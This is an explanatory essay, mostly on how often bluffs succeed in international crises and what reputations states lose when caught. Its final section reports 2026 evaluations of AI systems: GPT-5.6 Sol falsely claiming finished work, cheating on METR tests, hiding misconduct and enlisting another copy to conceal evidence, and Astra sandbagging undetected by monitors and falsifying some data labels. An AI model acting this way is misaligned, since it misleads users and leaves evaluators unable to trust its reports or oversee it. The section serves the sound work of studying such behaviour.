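Proving that it had disarmed would not have helped Iraq much if American leaders wanted to remove Saddam regardless. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians of the war into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its supposed links to terrorists. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. On the second view, the United States was the hawk in Baliga and Sjöström's model and would have invaded even if Iraq had proved that it was unarmed.

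American policy before 2003 gives this view some support. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it American policy to replace Saddam's government. Iraqi leaders knew this, which helps explain why they thought further admissions were pointless.

However, the United States held that policy for more than four years without invading. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 it was more willing to fight, but it still based its public case for war largely on Iraq's weapons. Many governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had them. Convincing proof that Iraq had none would have made the invasion much harder to justify, though it might not have stopped a president who had already decided to invade.

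The lack of proof had hurt Iraq long before then. In the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions step by step in return for partial compliance. In May 1995 Aziz told Saddam that the latest UN report had frustrated both countries, because the gap in Iraq's account of its biological weapons was too large for them to defend. A full declaration in 1991 would have given Iraq's sympathisers a much stronger case, though the United States could still have blocked a formal end to sanctions.

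## How often do bluffs succeed in international crises?

Nobody knows how often bluffs succeed. Investigators established that Iraq had no stockpiles by searching the country after the invasion. But when a bluff succeeds, the opponent gives way before any such test, and outsiders rarely learn whether the state that made the threat would have fought.

Researchers have better figures for military threats in general than for bluffs. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) found that states complied fully with about 41 per cent of explicit demands backed by a threat of force. When the state making the threat made no show of force, they complied only one time in eight. Some of these threats must have been bluffs, but the data do not identify which.

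### Why successful bluffs are hard to count

Suppose states make 100 threats, of which 60 are sincere and 40 are bluffs. Opponents cannot tell the two apart, so they give in to 40 per cent of each.

| | Opponent gives in | Opponent resists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere threats | 24 | 36, and the sender fights | 60 |
| Bluffs | 16 | 24, and the sender backs down | 40 |
| What a historian sees | 40 successes, sincerity unknown | 36 wars and 24 exposed bluffs | 100 |

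Suppose states make 40 bluffs and 60 sincere threats, and 40 per cent of each succeed. A historian who identifies bluffs by looking for states that backed down will find only the 24 that failed, so bluffing will look hopeless. If the historian also assumes that every successful threat was sincere, sincere threats will appear to have worked 53 per cent of the time (40 out of 76). Archives may help only a little. If documents reveal a quarter of the 16 successful bluffs, the historian will know of 28 bluffs, 4 of which succeeded, and will put the success rate at 14 per cent.

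Real records are even harder to interpret, because a state that backs down was not necessarily bluffing. It may have meant to fight and then lost an ally's support, or settled for a partial concession. Some leaders don't know in advance whether they will fight, which may have been true of Hitler in March 1936.

States also choose when to make threats. A government that is unwilling to fight will mostly bluff when it expects the opponent to yield, so the bluffs states try probably succeed more often than bluffs made at random would. But a state whose strength and determination are obvious may get its way without threatening anyone, so some of the easiest successes are missing from the record of threats.

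### Demands backed by force, 1918–2001

Sechser collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. Political scientists call these compellent threats. A deterrent threat warns an opponent not to do something it has not yet done.

His rules exclude several kinds of behaviour that matter in the history of bluffing. He excluded China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross the 38th parallel, because American troops had not yet crossed it. He also excluded cases in which a state seized something and then told its opponent to accept the loss, so the German march into the Rhineland would not count.

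Sechser included threats that may have been insincere. A challenger might not intend to fight, or might plan to attack whatever the answer, as some writers believe the United States did in Iraq in 2003. It might also want a refusal as an excuse for war, as Austria did with its ultimatum to Serbia in 1914. Sechser kept such cases because insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight, and a target has to respond to what it believes at the time.

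Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser counted only full compliance as success, but it can be hard to tell whether a threat caused the target to comply. He counts the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis as a success, although American pressure probably did more to end the operation.

The overall success rate is compatible with almost any success rate for bluffs. If 84 of the 210 threats were bluffs, the same proportion as in the invented example, the 87 successes could include all of the bluffs or none of them.

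Comparing different kinds of threat is more informative.

| Kind of threat or challenger | Successes | Threats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a demonstration of force | 81 | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without one | 6 | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger spends more on its military than the target | 59 | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spends less | 28 | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 6 | 33 | 18.2% |
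| All other pairs | 81 | 177 | 45.8% |
| Democratic challenger | 26 | 65 | 40.0% |
| Non-democratic challenger | 61 | 145 | 42.1% |

A demonstration of force here means that the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres after making its threat. The difference suggests that a bluff with no military activity behind it seldom works. But the demonstrations may not have caused the successes. Governments are probably more likely to mobilise over issues they care about deeply, and opponents may yield because they can tell this from other evidence. A bluffer can also mobilise if it has the means. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these can't replace an analysis that considers several factors together.

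*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* gives another reason for caution, because its results cast doubt on the theories that threats work better when a government ties its hands or sinks costs. Its dataset, drawn from more than 124,000 archival documents, covers every military mobilisation and verbal threat that American presidents have used since 1970 to make an opponent change its behaviour. The data come from one unusually powerful country, so the results do not refute Sechser's broader comparison. But they make it less likely that the 42 threats that failed without a demonstration would have succeeded if the challengers had moved some troops.

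Bluffs that aim to deter may succeed more often than those in Sechser's data. Many scholars think it is easier to stop a state from acting than to make it give something up. A state that hands over territory is publicly humiliated and may invite further demands, whereas a state that decides not to attack can deny that it ever meant to. Successful deterrent bluffs are even harder to find, because nothing visible happens when they work.

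### Do opponents take democracies more seriously?

If the fear of punishment at home keeps elected leaders from bluffing, opponents should take their threats more seriously. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) tested this idea against a rival one, that democratic leaders may be less willing to fight because voters suffer in wars and can remove the leaders who start them. If so, opponents may have more reason to suspect that democratic leaders are bluffing.

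Both ideas can explain why democracies rarely fight each other, so Schultz looked for a case where their predictions differ. In his model, a challenger threatens a target, which either gives in or resists. If the target resists, the challenger must either fight, or back down and incur audience costs. The threat is a bluff if the challenger would rather back down than fight. Targets should resist democratic challengers less often than other challengers if democracies bluff less, and more often if democracies are only more reluctant to fight.

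Schultz examined 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980. He counted a target as resisting if it responded with a military threat, display or attack of its own. He estimated that in a typical policy dispute between neighbouring minor powers, a non-democratic target would resist 43 per cent of the time if the initiator was not a democracy and 34 per cent if it was. If the initiator was a major power, the figures were 34 and 25 per cent. So being a democracy reduced an initiator's chance of meeting resistance by about as much as being a major power did.

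These estimates exclude disputes during the two world wars. When Schultz included them, the effect of democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Targets in general responded less often during the world wars, 41 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent otherwise. Many states were already fighting, but Schultz found that this did not explain why the effect of democracy weakened.

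Democracies may also pick opponents that are unlikely to resist. Schultz tested this by controlling for the lasting characteristics of each target, such as a general tendency to back down. His estimate of the effect fell from 0.40 to 0.28 on the scale of his statistical model. He thought this drop was too small to show that the choice of targets explained his result, but he could not rule that explanation out. For instance, a government might threaten a normally stubborn rival in a year when that rival was distracted.

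Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, challenged the evidence that democracies make more credible threats. They found few successful threats by democracies in the datasets researchers had most often used to test this idea.

Schultz's data illustrate the difficulty because they include any dispute in which one state threatened, displayed or used force. In about 27 per cent of cases, the initiator did not demand any change. Schultz reports that leaving out those cases did not affect his results. A target that took no military action might also have protested, stalled or ignored the threat rather than given in.

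When Sechser looked only at explicit demands and counted only full compliance, the democratic advantage disappeared. Democracies succeeded 40 per cent of the time and other states 42 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. His measure is closer to what a bluffer wants, which is compliance.

Schultz's and Sechser's results do not necessarily conflict. A state threatened by a democracy might be less inclined to escalate but no more inclined to comply. Democracies might also demand more, which would hide any advantage they had in being believed. Neither study directly shows whether democracies bluff less, but they give little reason to think that an elected government's threat gets better results than a dictator's.

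### Estimating bluffs from a model

Some researchers try to estimate how common bluffs are without identifying individual ones. They assume that states behave as a bargaining model predicts, then look for the costs and beliefs that would best explain how crises ended. Jeffrey Lewis and Schultz published one such method in 2003, and Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang published another in 2015.

Schultz's 1999 model shows how the reasoning works. Let the disputed prize be worth 1 and let *a* be the cost to the challenger of backing down. A bluffer gains 1 if the target gives in and loses *a* if it resists. If bluffing were profitable on average, more states would bluff and targets would resist more often. If it lost money on average, fewer states would try it. The two sides therefore settle at the point where a bluff breaks even. If *r* is the chance that it succeeds, then *r* = (1 − *r*) × *a*,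 which gives

*r* = *a* / (1 + *a*)

A third of bluffs succeed if the penalty for exposure is half the value of the prize, and half succeed if the penalty equals the value of the prize. Bluffs succeed more often when the penalty is higher because a high penalty discourages bluffing, so a larger share of threats are sincere and targets are more cautious about resisting. These figures apply when only some of the states that are unwilling to fight dare to bluff.

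If bluffs succeeded 41 per cent of the time, as the threats in Sechser's data did overall, the formula would put the loss from exposure at about 70 per cent of the value of the prize. This estimate is hard to check because researchers disagree about how to measure audience costs. It also assumes that targets cannot tell bluffs from sincere threats, so that both succeed equally often. Sechser's figures on demonstrations of force give some reason to doubt that assumption. If bluffers mobilise less often than states that mean to fight, and if mobilising does make targets more likely to comply, bluffs succeed less often than threats in general.

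### Evidence from laboratory games

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden intentions because the experimenter decides what each player earns from fighting or backing down, and so knows which players have a reason to carry out a threat. In a 2011 experiment by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter, threats that cost nothing to make deterred opponents in the early rounds of a game for money. In the worst case for cheap talk, opponents would have ignored such threats.

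This result is better evidence of how people react to threats than of how often governments get away with bluffing. A player in a laboratory risks a small sum and has no intelligence service to check what an opponent says. A government may consult generals, diplomats and allies before it responds, and its mistakes can kill people. The comparison is especially weak for the early rounds, when players have seen little of each other's behaviour, because rival states have often dealt with each other for decades. The experiment is most relevant to a first confrontation with an unfamiliar opponent, where it suggests that even an empty threat may work. However, the success rate in a game depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose.

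### Bluffs about resolve and bluffs about strength

Most of this evidence does not separate lies about what a state is willing to do from lies about what it is able to do. Schultz's model uses a single number for how much a state expects to gain or lose from war. That number is low if the state would probably be defeated, but also if it would probably win but does not think the prize is worth the casualties. A target that resists may doubt either the challenger's military strength or its willingness to fight.

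Sechser's data are more useful for studying bluffs about resolve, because every case includes a threat to fight unless the target complies. They suggest that targets often yield when the challenger also moves troops, and seldom when it does not. But the data do not show how many of the challengers that moved troops would have fought.

These data cover explicit threats, so they leave out most bluffs about strength. Hitler claimed in March 1935 to have matched Britain in the air, and Khrushchev announced in 1959 that he was mass-producing missiles. Neither statement was a demand, but each might have gained something by making other governments more cautious over several years. The data also don't record the deception when a state feigns weakness, as China may have done in 1950.

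In these data, threats succeeded 36 per cent of the time when the challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target did, and 60 per cent of the time when it spent less. Sechser has argued that a target has an extra reason to resist a powerful challenger, because yielding once may lead to more demands. If so, a state that exaggerates its strength could also make its opponent more stubborn.

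Another explanation is that the success rate of threats leaves out disputes in which the opponent gives way before any threat is made. Suppose a strong state has disputes with 100 others, and 70 of them give way without being threatened. It threatens the remaining 30, and 10 comply. A weak state also has 100 disputes, but only 10 opponents give way without being threatened. It threatens the 20 it thinks most likely to yield, and 12 comply. The weak state's threats succeed 60 per cent of the time and the strong state's only 33 per cent, yet the strong state has got its way in 80 disputes and the weak one in 22. A state that convinced others it was strong might also win disputes without having to make threats, and those gains would not be recorded.

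Studies of nuclear threats have the same problem. In Sechser's data, nuclear states succeeded in only 6 of 33 attempts to coerce states without nuclear weapons. He and Matthew Fuhrmann later wrote a book using 210 threats from the same period. According to a review of the book, the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, they counted a threat as successful only if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. *Standoffs*, a chapter in the book, concludes that nuclear states do no better than others when they make such threats. Sechser acknowledges that a 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal instead found that states with nuclear superiority tended to win crises more often.

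Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 per cent of the time. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help mainly when the states did not consider nuclear capabilities in their first decisions in the crisis. By the same reasoning, a false claim of strength that an opponent already believes may affect whether a crisis starts but add little once it has begun. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to count the demands, seizures and attacks that the false claim prevented.

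## What does a state lose when it is caught bluffing?

A state that threatens war and then backs down loses whatever it was arguing about. Other governments may also doubt its next threat. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how much this loss of credibility matters, partly because they have studied two kinds of reputation.

A state's reputations for honesty and resolve are beliefs that others form based on its past behaviour. A reputation for honesty is the belief that its threats and claims are true, and a reputation for resolve is the belief that it will fight when challenged. One action can affect the two differently.

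| What the state does | Reputation for honesty | Reputation for resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes without making a threat | Unharmed | Falls |
| Threatens, then backs down | Falls | Falls |
| Threatens, then fights | Rises | Rises |
| Promises peace, then attacks | Falls | Rises |

### Why most threats might be honest

Fearon's proof that words alone change nothing applies to a single dispute over a single prize. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), Anne Sartori asked what happens when states expect to face each other in a series of disputes with no known end. A state cares more about some disputes than others, so a government that would fight over one province may be almost indifferent to another.

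Suppose a state has a good record. When it cares enough about a dispute to fight, its opponent will often believe its threat. When it cares less, it is tempted to make the same threat and hope that the opponent gives way. But if the opponent resists and the state backs down, other governments will discount what it says for some time. It will then lose disputes that it could have won with a believable threat, or have to fight wars that such a threat would have prevented.

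To avoid this, the state usually concedes when it does not care enough to fight. Its opponents therefore have good reason to believe it when it does make a threat. Honesty has a price, because the state sometimes gives up things it could have won by bluffing, but it gains the ability to be believed over issues that matter more. Sartori concludes that threats can be credible without audience costs at home, and that military strength is not the only source of credibility. (In her publication list, MIT's *Research & Publications*, she warns of typing errors in the article's mathematics and recommends the appendix to her 2005 book, *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, instead.)

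A simplified calculation shows why some bluffing remains. Let *x* be the value of an issue over which the state would not fight, *r* the chance that the opponent resists a threat, and *L* the amount the state would lose in later disputes if its bluff failed. Bluffing pays when (1 − *r*)*x* is greater than *rL*, which means that

*x* > *rL* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose that being believed is worth 1 to the state in an average dispute, that other governments distrust an exposed bluffer for ten years, and that the state expects five disputes in that time. Its loss from being caught, *L*, is then 5. If opponents resist one threat in five, the state should bluff only over issues worth more than 1.25. If the issues it would not fight over are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 2, it will bluff over three-eighths of them and concede the rest. If it would fight in half of its disputes, about 27 per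 cent of its threats will be bluffs.

The bluffs therefore concern things the state wants badly, but not enough to fight for. The penalty for backing down comes here from foreign governments, rather than from voters as in Schultz's model. It also hurts those governments, because if they ignore a state that has been caught bluffing, they will sometimes ignore a true warning.

### Evidence on honesty

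*Deterrence by Diplomacy* tests the theory against the record of international disputes. Sartori examines whether a state's reputation for honesty affects the escalation of its disputes, and whether a defender's reputation affects other states' decisions to start disputes with it and its own decision to attempt deterrence. She presents the results as evidence that honesty matters.

A test of this kind has to identify states that other governments caught bluffing. Some states that back down were not bluffing, but this matters less here than when counting bluffs, because a reputation depends on what others believe. If foreign governments can't tell the difference, such a state will suffer much as a bluffer would.

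The way states respond to their own reputations is harder to account for. A government that knows others distrust it may make fewer threats, and only over issues for which it will clearly fight. Those threats may succeed fairly often, which would make the lost reputation look harmless. In 2003 Sartori published a statistical method for a related problem, in which researchers can see an outcome only in cases already selected by an earlier process.

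Her book also examines why the United States dismissed China's warnings in 1950. A theory based on honesty would explain the dismissal by pointing to earlier threats that China had not carried out. Slantchev's account of China's indecision does not require any such threats.

A state can also damage its reputation for honesty by lying about its weapons, as Iraq did. The damage is greatest where others cannot check its claims. Khrushchev's word about missiles mattered less once American satellites could photograph the launch sites.

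### The case against reputation

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that a record of backing down does little harm. He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats during the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. In his account, they asked whether the opponent had the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to make doing so worthwhile.

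Goebbels's reaction to the French threats of March 1936 fits this view, because he judged them by what France was doing at the time. Kennedy's reaction to Khrushchev in 1962 fits too, because Kennedy took the danger of war over Cuba seriously even though Khrushchev had abandoned two deadlines over Berlin.

Ted Hopf similarly found that Soviet leaders did not use American behaviour in less important regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological explanation, arguing that leaders attribute an enemy's retreat to circumstances but its firmness to character. On this view, a state could gain a reputation for resolve by standing firm but would not lose it by backing down.

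The German evidence is less one-sided than Press's conclusion suggests. The Luftwaffe analysts who thought after Munich that a war in Eastern Europe might stay local were drawing on the Allies' past behaviour. However, they did not decide on war, and they explained the Allied retreat partly in terms of power.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged Press's argument more directly in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that governments infer an opponent's interests partly from its past actions. If a state abandons a distant territory without a fight, its rivals may conclude that it does not care about such places. Years later they may say only that the state has no real interest there, without explaining how they reached that view. A historian could then record a judgement about interests and miss the reputation behind it. Press acknowledged this possibility but did not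 pursue it far.

They also argued, following Fearon, that he had looked at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis starts, both governments have already taken past behavior into account, so they mostly discuss new information such as troop movements. The effects of reputation should be more visible earlier, when a government is deciding whether to challenge another state.

In 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis in 1956 Britain had preferred to make deals over its former empire, most recently in Rhodesia. The Argentine leaders discussed this record before the invasion. Once the crisis had begun, they only repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight. But Britain sent a naval task force. Its reputation for making deals had made war more likely, because it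 led Argentina to expect that Britain would not fight.

### How much more often do others challenge a state that backed down?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each year and each pair of states, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They separated the challenger from the target because a government that has just backed down may start a dispute to repair its image. Counting those disputes too might have led them to mistake the state's own aggression for a loss of respect among its rivals.

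The study counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. This measure was highest in the following year and fell by a tenth of its original value each year until it reached zero. The researchers assumed this rate and also tried others, so it is not evidence of how quickly governments forget. They allowed for military and economic strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

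| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in the past ten years | More than two and a half times as high |
| The same, allowing for the number of recent disputes | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state to which the target had yielded | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded in a territorial dispute, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
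| No military victory in the past ten years, compared with one last year | 50 per cent higher |

The third comparison suggests that states learn from disputes they are not involved in, though they learn more from their own. The territorial result suggests that reputations apply mainly to similar issues, since backing down in a dispute over something else had no statistically significant effect on new territorial challenges. These limits count against Schelling's stronger claim that any retreat weakens all of a state's commitments.

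The result held in a different dataset of crises. It also held when the researchers compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, which rules out lasting differences between pairs as the explanation, but not temporary ones. For example, a government facing a revolt might yield one year and attract another challenge the next because it is still weak, even if nobody has changed their mind about its resolve. The figure for territorial disputes may also include old quarrels that resumed because the first settlement satisfied nobody.

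Even a large percentage increase in the risk of a challenge can leave that risk low, because most pairs of states have no dispute in a given year. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of challenging a state, doubling that chance raises it to only 2 per cent. The extra danger is greater for a state with many rivals, or for one that has backed down over territory that others also want.

The study measures a reputation for resolve. It counts states as having yielded whether they threatened war and then retreated or conceded without threatening anyone. A state whose bluff fails belongs in this group, so the results give a rough idea of how many more challenges it can expect, but they can't show how much of the increase comes from the lie. If Sartori is right, states that yielded after making threats should do worse afterwards than states that conceded honestly, at least when they next try to deter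 someone with words. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups.

Press's evidence is compatible with these statistics, because he studied how leaders judge an opponent once a crisis has started, while the statistics measure whether one starts. A state that has backed down may therefore face more challenges and still convince its opponent in the next crisis, by moving forces, that it will fight.

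A leader who fears for the country's reputation may also use force to restore it. President Gerald Ford responded aggressively when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, in 1975, partly to show that the United States still had the will to fight after Vietnam. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down in a crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. A failed bluff could therefore lead to a war that neither the original issue nor any new challenge would have caused.

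### Does the leader or the country pay?

Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith, in *Honest Threats* (2002), studied a model in which a reputation for honesty can belong to a leader or to a country. If it belongs to the country, foreign governments will also distrust the successor of a leader caught bluffing. If it belongs to the leader, the country can recover its credibility by replacing that leader.

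This gives voters a practical reason to remove a leader who bluffs and fails. Leaders whom voters can easily remove then have more reason to be honest, and foreign governments have more reason to believe them. The model therefore explains why voters would impose the audience costs that Fearon's theory assumes. Voters need not feel humiliated or angry, as long as they want a government that others believe.

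Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared states still under the leader who had yielded with states that had since changed leader. They found no statistically significant difference in how often other states challenged the two groups. This finding may not contradict Guisinger and Smith's model, in which a new leader brings a fresh start, because the data concern resolve and the model concerns honesty. A new president might persuade foreign governments that the lying has stopped, but not that the public has become more willing to fight.

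Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also regarded their evidence on leaders as incomplete. They suggested that whether the damage falls on the leader or the country might depend on the type of government, and they called for more research. A leader who is about to leave office has little to lose by bluffing if the damage is personal, but a successor will have to deal with any damage to the country.

### Later work

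Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed the debate in the journal *World Politics* in 2021. By then, researchers were asking less about whether reputation matters and more about when and to whom it matters. The disagreement between Press and his critics had already given researchers reason to ask when, since the two sides' evidence came from different stages of a dispute.

Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021) argue that a reputation for resolve is not enough to coerce an opponent. They note that most scholars attribute successful coercion to power and such a reputation, and argue that scholars have neglected assurances, a state's promises not to attack an opponent that complies. The United States has had plenty of power, yet Serbia ignored its demands in 1999, Iraq defied it twice, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons programme. They also cite a study of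 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete successes.

For a threat to work, the target must believe that the state will attack if the target refuses and leave it alone if it gives in. The second belief depends on the state's reputation for honesty, which a reputation for resolve cannot replace. Evidence that a government is eager to fight may strengthen its threat but weaken its promise of restraint. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq's leaders doubted that disclosing their weapons programs would bring them any reward.

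The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 renewed public arguments about credibility. RJISSF's *Roundtable 14 12*, an academic discussion that refers to a congressional report on the withdrawal, cites Press as well as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. The withdrawal was not a failed bluff, because the United States had announced that it was leaving. It gave rivals more reason to doubt American resolve than American honesty, though Afghans who had relied on American promises could reasonably disagree.

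### When few disputes lie ahead

Sartori's theory depends on the value of being believed later. In the earlier example, the state expected five disputes during the ten years in which others would distrust it. If it expected only one, it would lose 1 instead of 5 when a bluff failed. It would then bluff over seven-eighths of the issues it would not fight over, those worth more than 0.25, and about 47 per cent of its threats would be bluffs.

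Opponents who understood this would resist more often. If they resisted half of all threats, the state would bluff only over issues worth more than 1, and the share of bluffs among its threats would fall to one in three. But they would also resist half of its sincere threats, which would lead to more wars. Resistance can therefore limit bluffing by a state with little reputation to protect, but it is more dangerous than relying on a state's fear of losing its reputation.

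The problem is worse if everyone knows which dispute will be the last. The state then has no later reputation to protect, so its opponent has no reason to believe its threats. If threats won't be believed in the last dispute, the state also has no reputation to protect in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dispute. The states in Sartori's model avoid this because they never know which dispute will be the last.

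People do not always follow this reasoning. In an experiment separate from their work on cheap talk, Tingley and Walter (2011) varied the number of opponents each player would face. Players generally tried to build reputations, and this paid off, but some did not respond to the number of future opponents as the theory predicted. A government might likewise stay honest out of habit or principle, even when it has little to gain from honesty.

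In judging how much it could lose by being caught bluffing, a state also has to count future disputes with any other state that may be watching. Even if it never expects to face the same opponent again, it may have many other rivals, and the 60 per cent increase in challenges from states outside the original dispute suggests that some of them will notice a retreat. It has much less to lose if the issue is unlike any it expects to dispute later.

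Opponents have less reason to believe a state's warnings when it has few disputes ahead, even if it has never bluffed, because they know it would lose little by lying. To make a sincere threat believable, the state may have to do something a bluffer would be unlikely to do, such as mobilising its army.

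## Do current AI systems misstate what they can do?

Governments usually have to estimate a rival's strength from a distance. AI developers can test their own systems directly, but a system can still mislead them about its abilities. It may claim to have finished work it has not done, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

Tests published in 2026 show that some leading systems overstate what they have done, and that at least one can hide its ability when told to. There is much weaker evidence that a system would hide its ability without being told to.

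An estimate of an AI system's abilities can be wrong with or without deception. The system may make a false claim strategically, to influence how the listener reacts. It may make one out of habit, if its training rewarded answers that looked successful. Or it may make no false claim, and the test may measure its ability badly.

### False reports of finished work

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Like the other systems discussed here, Astra is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write, reason and carry out tasks such as programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

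In one test, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra programming tasks and counted how often their final messages misled the user, for instance by claiming to have checked work they had not checked. At the highest effort setting, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI picked the programming tasks because they tended to provoke false statements, and it left out the instructions it normally gives its models to discourage such statements. The results therefore do not show how often users encounter false reports.

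To simulate ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own employees' programming sessions and had both models, Astra and Sol, redo the last step. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6 per cent of Astra's attempts and 19.5 per cent of Sol's. The monitor looked for eleven kinds of misbehaviour, so overstated success accounts for only some of these flags.

OpenAI thinks misbehaviour in programming comes mostly from eagerness to finish the task and from reading instructions too loosely. If so, the false reports are more likely a habit from training than a strategy. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce them even if the model isn't trying to make users overestimate it. The improvement from Sol to Astra suggests that developers can weaken the habit, although OpenAI was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing progress.

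### Cheating on tests

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol obtained information about the expected answer that it was not supposed to have.

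| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, while counting it as success can make the estimate far too high. When METR excluded those attempts, it lost data on several of the most informative long tasks, and it already had few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

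METR considered none of the three figures reliable. Based on other test results and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR had to interpret suspicious successes, rather than the lack of evidence that American agencies faced when they disagreed about Soviet missiles in 1960.

The wide range of estimates is a measurement problem that Sol's own behaviour caused. That behaviour again looks like a habit, since a model that has learned to get tasks marked correct may use any method that works. METR also reports that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Those attempts are harder to explain as a habit of chasing scores, though they were meant to hide misconduct rather than ability.

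METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. UN inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem after 1995, when a failed search no longer proved much. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

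### One model, two scores

A test can also understate a model's ability even when the model is doing its best. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize runs the test, and its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with another.

In the standard set-up, used for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The second set-up used OpenAI's tools to keep Astra's earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

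| Astra's effort setting | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's tools, Astra did better at the lowest setting than it ever did in the standard set-up. Both columns are accurate. The standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while the other column shows what Astra can do with the tools OpenAI built for it.

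Comparing scores from different set-ups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard set-up. The difference in set-up explains part of that gap. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

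"Elicitation" is evaluators' term for the prompts, tools and set-up that bring out a system's ability. Poor elicitation probably explains Astra's 17.5 per cent, because the same model scored 98 per cent at the same effort setting with different tools. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Astra was weak at such puzzles, or suspected it of sandbagging.

### Underperforming on purpose

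A low score looks the same whether a model lacks the ability, lacks the right tools or is holding back, so evaluators also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs that it is failing on purpose.

This method worked less well on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, and its written reasoning contained less incriminating information than Sol's. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so they show that Astra can sandbag but don't show that it tends to. Because Astra can evade the monitors, it is also less reassuring when they find no sandbagging in other tests.

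Outside evaluators looked for deception that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI published their results alongside its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Astra assist with AI safety research at a simulated company and found no case of it sabotaging the work.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In some cases Astra later repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them. When told in the instructions that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels.

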